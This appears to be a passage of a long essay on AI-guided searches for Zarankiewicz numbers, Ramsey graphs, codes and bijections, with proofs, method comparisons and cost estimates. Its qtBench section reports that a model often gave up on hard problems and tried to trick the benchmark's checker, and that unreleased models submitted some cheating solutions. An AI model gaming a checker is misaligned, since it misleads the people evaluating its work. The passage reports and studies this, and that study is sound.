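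A Farkas certificate is a list of multipliers that proves a set of constraints has no solution. For example, suppose a ≤ 2, b ≤ 3 and a + b = 6. Adding the inequalities gives a + b ≤ 5, a contradiction. In larger problems each constraint must be multiplied by its own number before adding, but anyone who has the multipliers can check the contradiction by arithmetic. Afrasyab found them with ordinary floating-point software, converted them to exact fractions or whole numbers, and checked them again without rounding. Because of this exact check, an error in the floating-point software could not have made a false certificate pass, though it could have made certificates harder to find.

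### The six remaining profiles

Six profiles have fractional solutions, or at least no certificate at this stage, and need arguments that use whole numbers. One of them, with eighteen columns of six, three of seven and one of nine, can be excluded by hand.

These columns leave 23 of the 572 allowed appearances of row triples unused. Counting each unused appearance once for each of its three rows, as in Sadhu's argument for 9 by 23, gives a total of 69.

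Each row belongs to 66 triples and so has 132 allowed appearances. A column that contains the row uses 10 of them if it has six ones, 15 if it has seven and 28 if it has nine. The number left unused is therefore two more than a multiple of five for the four rows outside the column of nine, and four more than a multiple of five for the nine rows inside it. Summed over all the rows, the unused appearances number at least 4 × 2 + 9 × 4 = 44. The actual total is 25 higher. Any row above its minimum is above it by at least five, so at most five rows can be above their minimum.

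An outside row cannot be at its minimum of two, because it would then have to lie in either thirteen columns of six, or ten columns of six and two of seven, and neither is possible. In the first case, the thirteen columns have 65 ones in the other twelve rows. Any two rows are together in eleven triples, which can appear 22 times in total, and each column of six containing both rows uses four of those appearances. Two rows can therefore share at most five columns of six, so the other twelve rows have room for only 60 ones in the thirteen columns. In the second case, a similar count gives room for only 48 ones where 50 are needed.

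So all four outside rows are above their minimum, and at most one inside row can be, so at least eight inside rows have exactly four unused appearances. Another count of the same kind shows that each of these eight has ones in exactly two of the three columns of seven. There are only three such pairs of columns, so at least three of the eight rows share the same pair. Those rows also have ones in the column of nine, which completes an all-ones 3-by-3 submatrix.

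The other five profiles contain only columns with four to seven ones and are handled mostly by computer. In the profile with 16 columns of six ones and 6 columns of seven ones, every row has an unused number that is two more than a multiple of five, and these numbers total 126 over the 13 rows. If every row's unused number were at least 12, the total would be at least 156, so some row has an unused number of 2 or 7.

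Afrasyab then examined the possible columns through such a row. If the row has seven unused appearances and lies in five columns of six and five of seven, there are 8,641 possible patterns for the unused triples. Each pattern determines how many of the ten columns any two other rows share. These numbers form a 12-by-12 table, and because they come from only ten columns, the table's rank (its number of linearly independent rows) can be at most ten. All 8,641 patterns give a table with a rank above ten, so none of them can occur.

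Of the 6,733 patterns with eight columns of six and three of seven, four pass the test, and certificates exclude three of those. The fourth has a fractional solution, so Afrasyab listed all 285 ways to place its three largest remaining blocks. Grouped by symmetry, these form three types, and only one type can be completed around the row. It has four completions, and certificates show that none extends to a full matrix.

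The profile with three columns of five ones, ten of six and nine of seven required the most certificates, 5,405 for a single branch. The complete proof for 138 ones includes about 5.65 million exact checks that a number is not negative.

Exact certificates mattered at other sizes too. Afrasyab's earlier exploratory work had put the maximum at 125 for 15 by 17, the same as the May bound, and at 130 for 16 by 17. Matrices with 126 and 132 ones disproved both claims. The paper narrows the maximum for 16 by 17 to either 132 or 133.

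Afrasyab used OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol High for exploratory reasoning, programming, verification and preparing the manuscript, and takes sole responsibility for the mathematics. Language models therefore contributed to both the 13 by 22 matrix with 137 ones and the proof that 138 is impossible. Hou's paper has no statement on AI use and credits all the work, including the software, to Hou.

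## Whether ordinary search does as well

Bhan and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary search program on the same table sizes. The closest thing to a comparison came in August 2026, when Saurabh published better matrices for three of the May sizes, all found with a standard local search.

### Saurabh's search

The search holds one valid matrix at a time, meaning one with no all-ones 3-by-3 submatrix. It starts with a greedy fill, which adds ones wherever they keep the matrix valid, until no more fit. Then it deletes a few ones at random, a step called a kick, and fills the matrix again. If the new matrix has more ones, the search continues from it. Otherwise it returns to the previous matrix. The search uses no language model, no algebra and nothing learned from data. Every matrix it records is valid and therefore proves a lower bound.

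Saurabh gave the search 600 seconds each for 13 by 19 and 16 by 18. It made 215,624 kicks at the first size and 130,287 at the second, more than 200 a second in both cases. The 14-by-19 matrix came from an earlier run that did not record its kicks. The same program also found a 13-by-17 matrix with 110 ones, the maximum for that size.

| Size | May search | Saurabh's search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
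| 13 by 17 | 106 | 110 | 4 |
| 13 by 19 | 114 | 118 | 4 |
| 14 by 19 | 121 | 126 | 5 |
| 16 by 18 | 130 | 136 | 6 |

Bhan and colleagues ran their own verifier on all four matrices in July and reported no errors. They later confirmed to Saurabh that the new bounds improve on their table.

The time limits make the result more striking. Saurabh's 600-second limit is about as long as one 100-iteration phase of the May search, and every May search had at least three phases. Each phase included 100 calls to a language model and 100 program runs, so unless some ran in parallel, a call and a run together took about six seconds on average.

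The models' local searches were therefore short. The printed program for 16 by 16, for example, makes only 100 attempts to improve its matrix. Some of Saurabh's advantage may come from running one search for longer. Saurabh doesn't describe the computer, and a search that stops after a set time can give a different matrix when someone repeats it.

### The padding rule

Saurabh's other two bounds needed no search. Adding a row or column of zeros to a valid matrix cannot create an all-ones submatrix, because any submatrix that uses the new row or column contains a zero. The larger matrix is therefore valid and has the same number of ones, so the maximum number of ones cannot fall when a row or column is added. Saurabh calls this monotone padding.

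The May table broke this rule at all three sizes where Saurabh published a new matrix:

| Size | May bound | Smaller May matrix | Bound after adding zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 by 19 | 114 | 13 by 18, with 115 ones | 115 |
| 14 by 19 | 121 | 14 by 18, with 124 ones | 124 |
| 16 by 18 | 130 | 15 by 18, with 132 ones | 132 |

Comparing the finished entries with each other would have corrected all three without another call to a model.

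Saurabh's gains shrink from four, five and six ones to three, two and four when measured against the padded figures. The stronger comparisons between May matrices described earlier leave a gain only at 16 by 18. These corrections matter for judging what was already known about each number, but the original figures are fairer for comparing the two searches, because each search had to build its matrix at that size from scratch.

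Saurabh added an empty column to the 14-by-19 and 16-by-18 matrices, which gave 126 at 14 by 20 and 136 at 16 by 19. The May figures for those sizes were 125 and 132. Putting two ones in the new column raises the bounds to 128 and 138, but only 138 exceeds what the May matrices already gave.

### Why this is not a fair contest

An autonomous research system called NOVA chose Saurabh's three sizes, ran the searches and packaged the results. NOVA looks for sizes whose published bound is lower than the padding rule allows, and Saurabh gives this as the reason NOVA tried two of the three. The May search had visibly done badly at such sizes. At some other sizes it had already found the maximum, as Hou and Afrasyab later confirmed, so no local search could have beaten it there.

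Saurabh also lists no sizes where the local search failed, so it could have fallen short at many of the other May sizes. In particular, there is no result for 12 by 22, where only the Hadamard design reaches 132 ones. Random kicks might well get stuck a few ones below that total.

NOVA's involvement makes it harder to judge how useful the language models were in the May search. Saurabh's paper doesn't explain how NOVA works or who wrote the search code. The result shows that a search with no language model inside it can find better matrices at these sizes, but not how much human work went into setting it up. Saving that work is one of the main attractions of the May method, since the researchers supplied only a poor starting program and a scoring rule, and the models wrote the rest.

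The models often wrote a local search anyway, as in three of the seven printed programs. Similarly, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's programs for some geometric problems often checked a few small cases individually and then ran an optimisation procedure.

A search like Saurabh's is a classical method and takes few lines of code, so a current model could probably write one in a single call. That would save as much human labour as the May method does. The 300 or more iterations are then worth their cost only if repeated revision produces better programs than asking the model several times.

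### Evolution against repeated sampling

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The first method, repeated sampling, uses a model to generate many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, each time showing the model a random selection of the previous round's programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

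Every method had $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Higher is better in all of these examples:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in rounds | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
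| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |

The kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch one central sphere without overlapping, is the problem most like Zarankiewicz's. In both, the score is a whole number, and a candidate either meets the conditions or does not. The simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on this problem, but AlphaEvolve did far better than all three. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so this doesn't show that its evolutionary method was the reason.

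The comparison has two weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so a lucky or unlucky run could change the count. The simple methods also used Gemini 2.5 Pro for every call, while ShinkaEvolve divided its calls between Pro and two cheaper models. On the other hand, the team tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings, and Robert Lange, one of its developers, helped with the runs.

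In a separate test on ten programming problems, each method generated 50 programs per problem, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Repeated sampling did worse in ten machine-learning competitions, matching or beating a specialised system called AIDE in only two, while sampling in rounds did so in six. Showing the model earlier programs therefore seems to help on some tasks, even when the programs aren't selected by score.

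The team also found that the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the method. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes expert hints, but in only one of three without the hints. A better mathematical formulation also helped. On a problem where lower scores are better, all three methods had stopped at 0.3521, and reformulating the problem let them reach 0.3482. Restricting the 11-by-22 program to two cyclic blocks helped in the same way.

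Some evidence also favours evolution. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports its developers' own tests on circle packing, in which choosing parents by score beat both random search and hill climbing. Hill climbing started well but soon stopped improving. The random search, their version of repeated sampling, always starts from the same initial program and gives the model no feedback, so it may be a weaker baseline than asking for complete new programs.

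*ExpEvolve* (2026) gives stronger evidence for a newer evolutionary system, with three runs of 200 programs each. On a task called Hadamard, ExpEvolve averaged 0.926 or 0.921, depending on how it divided the 200 programs. Sampling in rounds averaged 0.835 or 0.664, and ShinkaEvolve averaged 0.647. Sampling in rounds, the simple method, again did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, but the better-designed ExpEvolve beat both. ExpEvolve's runs also agreed closely, while the other two methods had standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.17. With that much variation between identical runs, a single search per table size, as in the May paper, is a poor basis for ranking methods.

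Other systems also compete with OpenEvolve, the framework used in the May search. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), language-model agents design and run their own experiments. The paper tests this system on two tasks with three models each, using five runs per combination. In five of the six combinations, AgenticEvolve reached OpenEvolve's average final quality for less than the cost of a complete OpenEvolve run. In the sixth, it cost more, at $0.96 against $0.69. The comparison somewhat favours AgenticEvolve, because an OpenEvolve run may find its best program well before it ends.

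### Evolution against hand-written search

Some of the clearest comparisons with ordinary search come from packing problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten new records, found for $27.72, on the task from OpenEvolve's circle-packing test, with up to 114 circles. A language model repeatedly rewrote a solver, starting from a simple one that tries many random arrangements and improves each with standard numerical methods.

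That simple solver beat all ten old records before the first call to the model. Its total over all 12 test sizes was 59.39, compared with about 57.39 for the old records, and 14 rounds of rewriting raised it to 59.98. The starting solver therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the improvement. Most of the model's gain came from the first $4.96 of spending, which added 0.57 to the total, while the remaining $22.76 added 0.02. Without the starting solver's result, a reader would naturally have credited all ten records to the model.

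In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) searched for packings with general-purpose solvers and no language model. They wrote the geometric conditions as equations and inequalities for the solvers. For 32 circles in a square, this raised the best sum of radii from AlphaEvolve's 2.93794 to 2.93957. A typical run had 5,000 seconds to try random starting points and another 10,000 for the main search, on one processor core. Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells one of the solvers, but anyone can check the packings.

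This approach may not carry over to Zarankiewicz numbers. Circle packing has continuous quantities that a solver can adjust a little at a time, while a cell in a Zarankiewicz matrix can only be 0 or 1. The nearest equivalent is Tan's SAT solver, which was too slow for most of the open sizes.

The two approaches can also be combined. In *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026), people set a fixed search loop and a language model writes the three functions it uses, which create a starting arrangement, disturb it and improve it. The loop makes large disturbances first and smaller ones later, and keeps an arrangement only if it is at least as good as the best so far. This is close to Saurabh's cycle of kicks and refills, except that a model writes the individual steps.

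The test was to fit 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon:

| Method | Side of the outer hexagon |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 |
| GigaEvo, evolving complete programs | 3.9296 |
| General-purpose solvers | 3.9249 |
| ImprovEvolve | 3.9245 |

GigaEvo is the most useful comparison because Kravatskiy and colleagues built ImprovEvolve on it and ran both with the same time limits and evolutionary settings. The program ImprovEvolve produced for packing 11 hexagons also found new best packings for 12, 15 and 16, while GigaEvo's best program produced overlapping hexagons when there were more to pack.

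A similar design would suit Zarankiewicz numbers. People could keep the remove-and-refill loop fixed while a model evolves the rule for choosing which 1s to remove. Testing a single program on many table sizes would also avoid starting over for each size.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tests Zarankiewicz numbers, so the question needs a direct experiment. It could use the sizes whose maxima are now known, which are the seven known before the May paper and at least 14 more that the May and August papers settled. It could score each method by how often it reaches the maximum and how many ones short it falls. This would avoid judging a search against an upper bound that may be too high.

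The experiment needs at least three methods: the May search with its original schedule, repeated sampling from the same models, and a local search like Saurabh's with settings fixed in advance. The two methods that use language models should get the same instructions and the same spending limit. Comparing equal numbers of iterations would be misleading, because calls differ in price. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the same budget paid for 53 iterations of one method and 80 of another. The paper therefore compares results after equal spending, with three runs per setting.

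Processor time should have its own limit, since local search spends nothing on model calls and could otherwise run indefinitely. All three methods should have the same total time for running programs, and each should be able to use it for one long search or many short ones. Technical limits can also make an apparently equal comparison unfair. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) gave OpenEvolve and repeated sampling the same model and 25,600 samples each, but OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of the model's replies were cut off.

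Five runs per size would show how much the results depend on luck. The evolutionary search would cost about $1,600 to $3,200 for 105 runs at the May paper's price of $15 to $30 each, and repeated sampling would add the same amount. The local search would take about 53 hours on one processor if each run lasted half an hour. The models should also predate the August papers, so they cannot have learned the new matrices in training.

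If repeated sampling matched the May search, the models would be useful but the evolutionary loop would add little. If the local search matched both, the models' main benefit would be that nobody has to write the code. The result could also differ by table size. A fast local search may do well on irregular tables such as 16 by 18, while 12 by 22 would test whether random changes can find a highly regular design that a model can write as two short lists.

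## Which other combinatorics problems this kind of search has reached

The Zarankiewicz problem suits a search guided by scores. A computer can check a matrix exactly in under a second, and the number of ones can rise in steps of one. Many of the best matrices also have a pattern that a short program can produce.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave a similar list of conditions for FunSearch in 2023: a fast evaluator, a score that measures improvement rather than only pass or fail, and a program with one part for the model to rewrite. They excluded theorem proving because they saw no clear way to score an unfinished proof. In an earlier paper on the difficulty of approximating certain problems, Nagda and colleagues also listed a smooth score as a requirement. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles without one.

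A short description of the best object helps but is less essential. If none exists, the models can still write a search program, as they did for the 11-by-21 matrix.

### Ramsey numbers

Bhan and colleagues adapted their scoring from a search for Ramsey graphs. The Ramsey number R(r,s) is the smallest n for which every graph on n vertices contains r vertices all joined to one another or s vertices no two of which are joined. As with Zarankiewicz numbers, a single example proves a lower bound. For example, a graph on 60 vertices with no triangle and no set of 13 vertices with no two of them joined shows that R(3,13) is at least 61.

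Sources disagree about how many bounds the Ramsey team improved, because the paper grew. Radziszowski (1994), in *Small Ramsey Numbers*, a survey now in its 18th revision, credits the team with five bounds as of 24 April 2026, each raised by one. In May, Bhan and colleagues mentioned seven. The current version by Nagda and colleagues has nine:

| Ramsey number | Earlier lower bound | AlphaEvolve's bound | Gain |
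|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) | 60 | 61 | 1 |
| R(3,18) | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| R(4,13) | 138 | 139 | 1 |
| R(4,14) | 147 | 148 | 1 |
| R(4,15) | 158 | 159 | 1 |
| R(4,16) | 170 | 174 | 4 |
| R(4,18) | 205 | 209 | 4 |
| R(4,19) | 213 | 219 | 6 |
| R(4,20) | 234 | 237 | 3 |

Two of the larger gains, for R(4,18) and R(4,19), replaced bounds that earlier researchers had derived from other Ramsey numbers without building a graph of that size. AlphaEvolve also matched the best known bounds for 26 other Ramsey numbers. For the two smallest, R(3,3) and R(3,4), the model reproduced graphs from memory.

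Random starting graphs were enough for only a few small Ramsey numbers, such as R(3,8) = 28. For all nine new bounds, the programs started from circulant graphs or other algebraic graphs. The matrices of circulant graphs use the same cyclic shifts as the 11-by-22 program.

The program for R(3,13) first finds a large cyclic graph that meets the conditions and then adds one vertex at a time. A new vertex could turn a set of 12 unconnected vertices into a forbidden set of 13, so the program tries to join it to at least one vertex in every such set. It then changes edges to remove any remaining violations, giving more weight to whichever kind is more common.

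The team mainly contributed the scoring and the overall search procedure. Each program seemed specific to its Ramsey number, and running it for a long time on other Ramsey numbers did not help.

In August, Yu (2026), in *Ramsey number $R(4, 20) \ge 252$*, raised one of the nine bounds from AlphaEvolve's 237 to 252. Yu had noticed that the recorded bound jumped from 242 for R(4,21) to 314 for R(4,22), which suggested that the bound for R(4,21) was weak. The new bound comes from a graph with 251 vertices arranged in a circle, where two vertices are joined if the distance between them around the circle is one of 32 chosen values.

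Yu chose the values using fifth powers modulo 251, much as the 12-by-22 program uses squares modulo 11. These powers divide the 125 possible distances into five classes of 25. Yu searched only within pairs of classes, choosing 32 of 50 distances by random selection and local search. AlphaEvolve's program for R(4,20) also started from circulant graphs but did not restrict the distances this way. Yu used xAI's Grok 4.6 to help with the literature search, checking and writing.

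Newer models have also improved Ramsey bounds without an evolutionary loop. *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (Cremer, October 2026) raised the lower bound on R(6,8) from 134 to 135 and the one on R(8,10) from 343 to 345. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote and ran the search code, while Cremer set the goals and suggested strategies. Radziszowski had described the R(6,8) bound as seemingly weak but hard to improve.

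The agent started with published graphs, copied one vertex, and removed the forbidden sets of vertices, or conflicts, that this created. For R(8,10), the first copy produced 10,146 conflicts, and the agent removed them all in about half an hour. This raised the bound to 344, less than two hours after Cremer first asked the agent to improve a bound. GPT-6 Pro also reached 344 in other ChatGPT conversations, after a one-line request to improve it. Nagda and colleagues had written in their paper that it was unclear whether direct prompting could find structures of this kind.

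The R(6,8) search also shows why a count of violations can be too coarse a score. It got stuck with seven conflicts, so Cremer compared 12 such graphs by the minimum number of new conflicts a repair would create. In the chosen graph, 43 changes had lowered that minimum from 17 to 8 while leaving the seven conflicts in place. Further search from there eventually removed every conflict. In short controlled tests from a graph with seven conflicts, neither a search guided only by the number of conflicts nor one guided by a finer score reduced that number. The longer searches differed in too many ways to compare, so another approach might also have worked.

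### Error-correcting codes

A binary linear code is a set of strings of n bits, called codewords, in which adding any two codewords bit by bit, without carrying, gives another codeword. A code that encodes k bits of information has 2^k codewords. Its minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions in which two different codewords differ. A receiver can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, so researchers keep tables of the largest d known for each n and k.

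In *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues (2026) found seven record codes with a system built on ShinkaEvolve. Standard modifications of these codes improved 22 table entries in all, at lengths from 171 to 201. The largest gain raised the minimum distance from 69 to 72 for codes of length 184 and dimension 21. Markus Grassl, who maintains the tables, checked and accepted the codes.

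The problem fits the conditions well. With k = 21, a code has about two million codewords, and the evaluator can find its exact minimum distance d in seconds. Distance alone gives little guidance because many different codes share the same value, so the team ranked codes with equal distance by how many codewords have exactly d ones, preferring fewer. If that number fell to zero, the minimum distance would rise. This tie-breaker therefore measures progress towards the next record, whereas the second matrix in the Zarankiewicz score mostly rewards copying the first.

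Six of the seven codes have short descriptions based on cyclic shifts. The seventh comes from a known code of length 240. Deleting 40 of its positions only lowered the minimum distance from 104 to 77, which is one more than the previous record for length 200.

People supplied much more knowledge than in the May search. The team gave the models 87 hand-written functions for building and improving codes, and chose the values of n and k. They had noticed that the best known distance for k = 21 stayed at 64 for every length from 165 to 173. They suggested starting from two cyclic blocks of length 85, because x^85 − 1 has factors of degree 1, 4, 8 and 8, which add up to 21. Five of the seven record codes came from such a starting point.

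The team also prompted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly for two of the sizes:

| Length n, with k = 21 | Earlier record | Direct prompting | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 64 | 65 | 66 |
| 200 | 76 | 77 | 77 |

Direct prompting thus beat both old records, and the evolutionary search did better than direct prompting at only one of the two lengths. Seddas and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts might have closed the gap. They see their system's main advantage as being able to use one procedure for many sizes, without a new prompt for each.

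*Automated Discovery of Improved Constant Weight Binary Codes* (2026) concerns codes in which every codeword has the same number of ones. It uses CPro1, a system with no evolutionary loop, in which a language model proposes many independent strategies and writes a fast program for each. CPro1 tunes the programs on cases with known answers, then tries the best ones on open cases. It had earlier improved on FunSearch's results for codes that correct deleted bits.

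Evolutionary search has done less well where evaluation takes a lot of computation. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to count the ways of dividing certain ordered sets into chains that are symmetric about the middle level. The search hit computing limits beyond small cases and was sensitive to the choice of score. Its lower bounds were weaker than existing ones, although the project aimed to study the algorithms rather than set records.

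### A record from an ordinary chat

The degree/diameter problem asks for the largest graph in which no vertex has more than a given number of neighbours and any two vertices are within a given number of steps. In June, *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem* (Mizuno, 2026) improved two records for graphs with a limit of five steps. With at most 12 neighbours per vertex, the record rose from 29,621 vertices to 34,992, and with at most 16 it rose from 132,496 to 147,456.

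Mizuno used GPT-5.5 Pro through the ordinary ChatGPT website, in 52 rounds of conversation over six days, with no automatic evaluator or population of programs. The model first tried to repair graphs that nearly worked, but changing one rule to connect two vertices could disconnect others. Some graphs seemed numerically close to success, but their defects were not confined to a few places. A score based on the number of connected pairs could have led a search towards these dead ends.

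In round 3, Mizuno told the model that local improvement seemed unlikely to produce a good graph. In round 23, Mizuno asked for a new principle, and the model proposed the one behind both records. The construction starts with a small graph, which in the final version has 144 vertices with four neighbours each, and replaces each vertex with q^5 points. The two records use q = 3 and q = 4, which give 144 × 243 = 34,992 and 144 × 1,024 = 147,456 vertices.

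Each step along an edge of the small graph has q possible landing points, so a five-step route has q^5 possible combinations, exactly the number of points at its destination. If every combination leads to a different point, a single route reaches every point there.

This reduces the problem to two checks on small objects. The first is that every ordered pair of the 144 vertices (20,736 pairs, including each vertex paired with itself) has a five-step route that never immediately turns back. The second involves the edges, which carry four kinds of label that determine how the points move. For each of the 324 possible sequences of labels along a five-step route, a 5-by-5 matrix must be invertible, which guarantees that different choices lead to different points.

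The record therefore needed a finite object, a fast exact check and a compact structure, but not a score that rises gradually. The evolutionary loop needs such a score to rank failed attempts, but a model can do without it if it finds the right structure.

It is hard to say how much Mizuno's guidance contributed. Of 44 requests to continue, 31 added no new instruction, and the first complete record graph came after a run of eight such requests. Mizuno set the standards for the construction by repeatedly asking for ideas with a mathematical reason to succeed, but did not suggest its components. This was a single conversation, and the model may also have drawn on other chats in the same account.

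### When a near miss is worthless

A valid 13-by-22 matrix with 136 ones proves a lower bound, even though 137 is possible. Some other problems don't allow this kind of partial success. For example, a bijection pairs off all the members of two sets, so a rule that fails for even one member is not a bijection.

Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, tried OpenEvolve on three bijection problems. They scored each proposed rule by the share of the target set it reached, how rarely its outputs repeated, and how many outputs belonged to the set. A language model also rated the programs for simplicity and cheating.

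In one problem, the search found a known bijection after 60 iterations, although direct prompting had failed. The score, which was the share of the target set reached, gave little guidance because it took only ten different values across the 26 different rules that the 73 programs defined.

Another problem was to find a bijection between certain lattice paths and the orderings of the numbers 1 to n that contain no three numbers in decreasing order. For n = 4, the best rule produced 13 of the 14 orderings, and its three scores averaged about 0.95. However, it produced only orderings that also avoid a second pattern, and for n = 5 just 34 of the 42 target orderings do, so the rule fits worse. GPT-5 had given a correct bijection when asked directly, but the OpenEvolve runs with various settings never found one.

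The remaining problem was open and involved Dyck paths, which are staircase paths from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner that never go below the diagonal. Each path has two numbers, its area and its bounce, and the task was to find a bijection that exchanges them. The search produced a program with a nearly perfect score, but the program searched through the paths to find a suitable partner for each one. Brown and colleagues rejected it because it did not explain why a partner always exists.

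Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, collected 29 open combinatorics problems and one solved problem, for calibration, in a benchmark called qtBench. Nine ask for bijections, and the other 21, including the solved one, ask for rules that explain the coefficients of polynomials. For example, the coefficients of 1 + 2q + q² + q³ add up to five, the number of Dyck paths on a 3-by-3 grid. A rule must give one path the value 0, two paths the value 1, one the value 2 and one the value 3. Counting the whole cells between the path and the diagonal does this, and it works for every grid size.

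A Zarankiewicz program can prove its bound by printing a stored matrix, but a qtBench answer has to give a natural rule. Even a perfect numerical match is not enough, because a program could assign values to paths until the totals agree. The benchmark's checker therefore limits code length and stored data, and tests whether the answers stay the same when the objects arrive in a different order. A language model then judges whether the rule is genuine. In a test with 51 genuine and 51 cheating programs, it classified all 102 correctly.

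The team gave GPT-6 Astra two hours on each problem, and no solution passed both the checker and the judge. The model's written reasoning showed that it often gave up on problems it considered too hard and tried to trick the checker instead. The team had told it what counted as cheating, and the same model, acting as the judge, recognised every cheating program in the test.

OpenAI's unreleased models did much better, proposing solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of these solutions genuine and four clear cases of cheating, and are still assessing the other seven. These are informal assessments, not confirmation that the solutions are correct or new. OpenAI also used its own setup, so the improvement over GPT-6 Astra may not be entirely due to stronger models.

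Three of the ten genuine solutions are counterexamples showing that the requested rule cannot exist. If it did, the polynomial's coefficients would count objects and so could not be negative. The models found negative coefficients beyond the range of the supplied data, including a constant term of −528. A search scored only on the supplied data could have found a rule that matched every value without revealing that the problem had no solution.

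The qtBench team let its agents choose their own strategies, so GPT-6 Astra's failure is not a direct test of evolutionary search. Brown and colleagues' experiments are closer to a direct test, and in them a higher score did not reliably bring a program closer to a solution. OpenAI's models also proposed a bijection for the area and bounce problem, which OpenEvolve had failed to solve. The models were guided by a known algebraic proof that such a bijection must exist. This proposal is one of seven that the qtBench team has not finished assessing.

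## What the thirty dollars covers and what a solution costs

Bhan and colleagues estimate that each table size cost $15 to $30, depending on how many iterations the search needed, and that a phase of 100 iterations took about ten minutes. At that speed, the three phases every search went through took half an hour, and running all 51 searches one after another without extra phases would have taken about 26 hours. They don't break down the cost, but since it rose with the number of iterations, most of it probably paid for calls to the language models.

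### Rebuilding the estimate

A cost of $15 to $30 over 300 iterations averages 5 to 10 cents per iteration, but the models differ widely in price. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one, and charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens when it came out, as TechInformed reported. Gemini 2.0 Flash costs $0.10 and $0.40, according to AnotherWrapper's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Pricing* (2026), which makes Opus at least 50 times as expensive per token.

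Bhan and colleagues don't report how long their prompts and replies were. Suppose that each prompt has 8,000 tokens, enough for instructions and several programs, and each reply has 3,000. A call to Opus then costs 4 cents for the prompt and 7.5 cents for the reply, or 11.5 cents in all, and a call to Flash costs about 0.2 cents. The third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was cheaper than Opus, so 11.5 cents is a safe upper limit for its calls. With the expected mix of calls, three phases cost:

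| Model | Expected calls | Cost per call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 160 | $0.002 | $0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | at most $0.115 | at most $4.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | $0.115 | $11.50 |

The total is between $12 and $16, close to the low end of the team's estimate. Each extra phase adds about 60 calls to Opus and $7, so a search with two extra phases costs $26 to $30. The published range fits searches of 300 to 500 iterations, and a $30 search of 500 iterations costs 6 cents per iteration instead of 10. The token counts are guesses, and other combinations would fit too. But if the three models' calls were similar in length, Opus accounted for at least about 70% of the cost, whatever that length was.

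By the same figures, three phases with Flash alone cost about 60 cents per size, so the team could have run the missing test on all 51 sizes for about $31, roughly the price of one expensive search.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists the newer Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 per million tokens, which would reduce the cost of the 100 Opus calls from $11.50 to $9.20. Anyone can still repeat the search with the original model, which Anthropic sells as a legacy model and will not retire before 5 February 2027 (Dubach 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

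### What the estimate leaves out

The $15 to $30 covers one run of the finished method. Bhan and colleagues found their schedule by experiment, but they don't say how many trial runs this took or what those cost. Ten discarded trials at the same price would have cost another $150 to $300.

Staff time was probably the largest expense. Someone had to choose the table sizes, adapt the scoring formula, set up OpenEvolve, check the matrices and write the paper. At an assumed $50 an hour, 27 hours of this work would cost more than the searches for all 44 open cases, even at $30 each.

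The thirty dollars also doesn't cover the upper bounds needed to establish exact values. In the three closed cases, other people had already proved them. At 13 by 22, finding the best matrix presumably cost about as much as in the other cases, but closing the case also required Afrasyab's long proof.

### The price of an attempt and the price of a solution

At $15 to $30 each, the 44 open cases cost $660 to $1,320 in total. Three of them closed, so the total works out to $220 to $440 per closed case. If the seven cases with known maxima are included, the total rises to between $765 and $1,530, or $255 to $510 per closed case.

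Running the search at one more table size should cost $15 to $30. A lower bound costs the same, because every run produced one. Someone who wants exact values, and can't tell in advance which sizes will close, should expect to pay $220 to $440 for each. This higher figure charges the full cost of the other 41 runs to the three closed cases, even though some of those runs produced valuable bounds, including at least five that are exact.

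The price per closed case also depends on what is known when it is calculated. Together with the 2016 table by Collins and colleagues, the May matrices settle eight cases instead of three, which lowers the price to between $83 and $165 per case without any further search. The three cases that the team reported all follow from the 12-by-22 matrix, so a single successful search at that size would have closed them for $5 to $10 each, but nobody could have planned that without already knowing about the design.

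In general, let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. On average there are (1 − p)/p failures for every success, so

cost per solution = cost of a successful attempt + (1 − p)/p × cost of a failed attempt.

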